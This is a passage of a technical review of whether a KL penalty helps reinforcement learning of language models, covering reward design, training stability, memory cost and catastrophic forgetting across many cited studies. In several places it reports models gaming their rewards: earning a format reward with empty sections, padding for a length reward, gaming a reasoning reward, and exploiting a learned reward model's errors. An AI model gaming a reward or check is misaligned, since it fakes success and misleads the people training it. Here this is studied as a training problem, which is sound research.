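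Other projects ran into this problem. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a reward for using the right format, which included a marked section for the model's observations. The model sometimes earned the reward while leaving the section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by adding more empty sections. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) combined an answer check with a reward for sound reasoning. Without the answer check, the reasoning reward rose faster at first, but the policy was gaming it and its answers stayed poor.

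These failures show that a rule can be as exploitable as a reward model. They are weaker evidence for the penalty, because it would do little to prevent them at the strengths common in this kind of training. At β = 0.001, a policy that always writes an exploit that the reference model writes once in a thousand responses incurs a penalty of only 0.007, against a reward of 1, so fixing the rule is the better remedy.

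### How far long reasoning has to move

*DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a policy learning long reasoning can move far from the initial model. But a penalty is meant to limit such movement, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that the extra movement improves the answers.

DAPO's ablation does not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty. It starts from GRPO, which scores 30 points on AIME 2024, and adds five other changes in turn, with the score after each shown in parentheses: ignoring responses that hit the length limit (36), raising the upper clipping limit (38), adding a graduated penalty for excess length (41), weighting every token equally (42), and replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong (50).

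Hu and colleagues did test it, by training a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO and a separate critic, with a KL term in the loss, in the reward, or in neither. Training with neither gave the best average on three benchmarks and the largest growth in response length, while both kinds of KL term slowed learning. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in a further test on a Llama model. They report the comparison as training curves, without final scores in the text, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, against 47.0 for DeepSeek's model trained from the same base, and took a tenth as many steps. But the two runs also differed in algorithm and data, so the penalty may not explain the difference in speed.

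Two other ablations had results in the same direction. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run that continued from an earlier stage of training. With k3 in the loss, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero as the policy returned to the reference model. This is good evidence against the β used in that run, though a smaller one might have allowed more progress. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 changed the scores as follows.

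| Task | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Answering questions about images | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Locating objects | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 57.8 | 57.2 |

The stronger penalty also did not keep training stable. For about 200 steps, the model wrote very long, often nonsensical responses before returning to normal.

However, a model can improve without its responses growing much longer. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained translation models and found that responses grew longer when β was zero, but most of the improvement came before step 400, when the responses had not yet grown much. A task like this gives less reason to let the policy move far from the reference model.

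Removing the penalty can also make training fail. The visual-spatial project found that training easily collapsed with β = 0 and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. That is surprising, since 100 nats of drift would incur a penalty of only 0.01. One possible reason is that even a tiny KL term in the loss gives a gradient on prompts whose responses all score the same, where GRPO otherwise has none. The researchers suggest that the cause may be specific to their task. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can stabilise asynchronous training.

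*Where to Look* (2026) gives a more worrying example. It used GRPO to train a model that moves through a scene to reach a target viewpoint, starting from a supervised model that scored 24.8. The score fell to 15.0 at β = 0.05 and to 9.4 at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the harm from a bad training set-up but did not make the set-up work.

The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero started with base models, which had learned to continue text but had not been fine-tuned for reasoning. ProRL started with a model that could already write long chains of reasoning, and it kept a penalty but periodically reset the reference model. ProRL argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models, and that a penalty still helps stability when the starting model is good. This is plausible, because such a model needs to change less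 and has more existing ability that training could damage. ProRL also shows that a model can keep improving over a long run with a penalty if the reference model is reset along the way.

### What the reference model costs

Liu and colleagues also argue for removing the penalty because the reference model uses memory and computation. Hu and colleagues add that the penalty takes time to tune and complicates the code.

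Dropping the penalty saves a moderate amount of memory and computation. At the byte counts used earlier, removing a full-size reference model saves 11% of the memory under GRPO, excluding activations. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also trains a critic as large as the policy, it saves only 6%. The reference model's pass over a response takes about a third as much arithmetic as a training pass, which also computes gradients, and generating the response usually takes longer than either pass. With LoRA or shared frozen layers, the reference model needs even less extra memory. These savings are a good reason to drop the penalty only if it isn't helping.

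### Drift and forgetting

The last premise has the most detailed evidence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much a model forgets when it learns something new through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks of other abilities, such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Because the training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach.

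With reinforcement learning, performance on the other benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the other benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

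Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They needed hundreds of runs, so they used a small network that classified images of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so there were many correct solutions at different distances from the starting network. The table shows, for each measure, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

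| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL, KL(π, π_ref), on the new task | 93% |
| Change in internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Change in weights | 34% to 58% |

Forward KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting for the language models. The usual RLHF penalty is reverse KL, which predicted forgetting nearly as well as forward KL in the small network.

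Another test makes it more likely that distance matters, whatever the training method. The researchers calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least KL from the starting network, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off.

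Reinforcement learning usually stays closer to the starting model than supervised training does, because it learns from responses the policy already writes. Suppose the starting model writes one correct solution 20% of the time, another correct solution 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps the two solutions in the same proportion, at 67% and 33%, and its KL from the starting model is 1.2 nats. Now suppose supervised training teaches the model to always write a correct solution from another model, one that the starting model would write once in a million times. The KL would then be 13.8 nats.

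Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward and no penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that earn full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that a vanishingly small KL penalty selects the same policy, so in theory the explicit penalty would be redundant.

The theorem assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted samples almost exactly, which ordinary gradient steps do not do. If gradient steps directly adjust the logits of the three outcomes in the example, the first step raises the logit of the 20% solution twice as much as that of the 10% solution. The ratio of their probabilities then rises above two to one, toward the mode collapse described earlier. Sampling from the policy therefore reduces drift but does not guarantee the smallest possible drift.

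The source of the training data still seems to matter more than the penalty. On the chemistry questions, a method that learned only from the policy's correct responses behaved much like GRPO. A method that also used wrong answers, but took all its examples from elsewhere, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to the policy's own samples rather than the KL term. It found that supervised fine-tuning forgets much less if the model generates new training data at every pass, but that data from the initial model alone is not enough.

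### Challenges from 2026

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) partly supports this account. It trained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting. Switching to supervised fine-tuning brought forgetting back, but so did removing LoRA or the large pretrained model. In these experiments, training on the policy's own samples was therefore necessary but not sufficient to keep forgetting low.

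*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on new tasks and found that both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL from the starting model grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, saw the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because the first study compares models by KL and the second by performance on the new task.

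Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case that does not fit so well. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and the reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised model even though its KL was larger. It also kept 68% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that the original model used for the task, against 52% for the supervised model. They suggest that preserving these internal mechanisms matters more than keeping outputs close to the original model's.

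This does not refute the result from Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the benchmarks for old abilities, not on the new task. They also applied reinforcement learning to the supervised model instead of starting both methods from the original, and they studied only one model. Still, a small KL can't be the only way to retain an ability.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier tests made reinforcement learning look better than it is by using very similar tasks or old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining. Their benchmark has five recent visual tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, which the model learns in sequence. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks badly. GRPO's KL penalty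 did not prevent this, and it slowed learning on new tasks.

Their explanation is that GRPO measures KL only on prompts from the current task. A model could keep its answers about financial charts close to the reference while its medical answers changed completely. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H K / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length and K is the average KL per token on the old task's text. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 100 tokens, a KL of 0.0002 nats per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.02 nats the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound therefore guarantees retention only when the policy hardly changes on the old task, and a penalty on other prompts does not ensure even that.

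Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting, which seems to contradict this. But a quantity can predict forgetting across many runs on the same task without being a good training target. Luo and colleagues point out that KL on the new task is informative only if that task is similar enough to the old one.

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) makes the same criticism of the penalty, but also warns against long training without a safeguard. It found that open reasoning models had become worse at basic abilities such as perception and staying faithful to the input. As a remedy, it proposes replay, which mixes general tasks into the training data.

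Replay can also use the starting model as a teacher. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) tested this in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own responses. It added coding prompts on which the starting model acted as teacher. Five of eight scores outside the training domain improved, with AIME 2025 rising by 6.67 points, while the score on the training task fell by 0.18 points. This amounts to placing a KL penalty on the prompts where one wants to preserve the model's behaviour.

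Luo and colleagues avoid using old data by penalising changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. They report less forgetting at three model sizes. Changes in weights predicted forgetting poorly in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, so an independent test of this method would be useful.

### What published recipes do

Developers of closed models publish little about such choices. *DAPO* says that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and even DeepSeek-R1 leave out key training details. The recipes below are all from open projects in 2025.

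| Model or recipe | Reward | Critic | KL penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Answer check | None | None | Long reasoning moves far from the initial model |
| Oat-Zero-7B (Liu and colleagues) | Answer check | None | None | No distribution shift, and lower cost |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Answer check | Separate network | None | Better stability and scores, and less tuning |
| Skywork-OR1 | Answer check | None | None | The penalty pulls the policy back to the reference |
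| *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) | Answer check | None | Yes | Limits the distance from the reference |
| Visual-spatial model | Rules | None | Yes, as low as 0.0001 | Training collapses without it |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rules and learned rewards | None | Varies by domain | Some domains benefit from a weaker penalty |

Secondary accounts can be unreliable on this point. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, gives DAPO's objective with a KL penalty, although the DAPO paper removes it. The survey also describes Kimi k1.5, another 2025 reasoning model, whose training recipe adds a k2 penalty. Dropping the penalty was therefore common but far from universal, even among reasoning models.

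### Learned rewards and checked answers

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) isolated the effect of the reward by training language models using PPO with β = 0 and either the true reward or a learned reward model. The task was to combine N numbers into a target K, and a program can check every answer. With the true reward, performance kept improving, including on puzzles unlike those in training. With the reward model, performance improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy produced responses absent from the reward model's training data.

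Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong penalty prevented the policy from learning and a weak one did not stop the decline. The researchers instead tried restricting the policy to tokens that were reasonably likely under the reference model. The policy needed some restraint because the reward was learned, but a KL penalty was not necessarily the right kind.

Tasks such as writing proofs are harder because there may be no simple way to check the result. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model according to the probability it gives to a known answer after writing its reasoning. On proofs, the reasoning tended to shrink during training, and a larger penalty coefficient β helped keep it from becoming trivial. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, by contrast, the penalty held back the growth of responses.

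DeepSeek-V3.2 is trained both on tasks where a rule can check the answer and on open-ended tasks scored by a learned reward model, and its developers vary the penalty between them. They found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, where answers can be checked by rule. This finding doesn't support dropping the penalty everywhere, because on open-ended tasks β = 0 leaves the policy free to exploit the reward model's errors unless developers restrain it in some other way.
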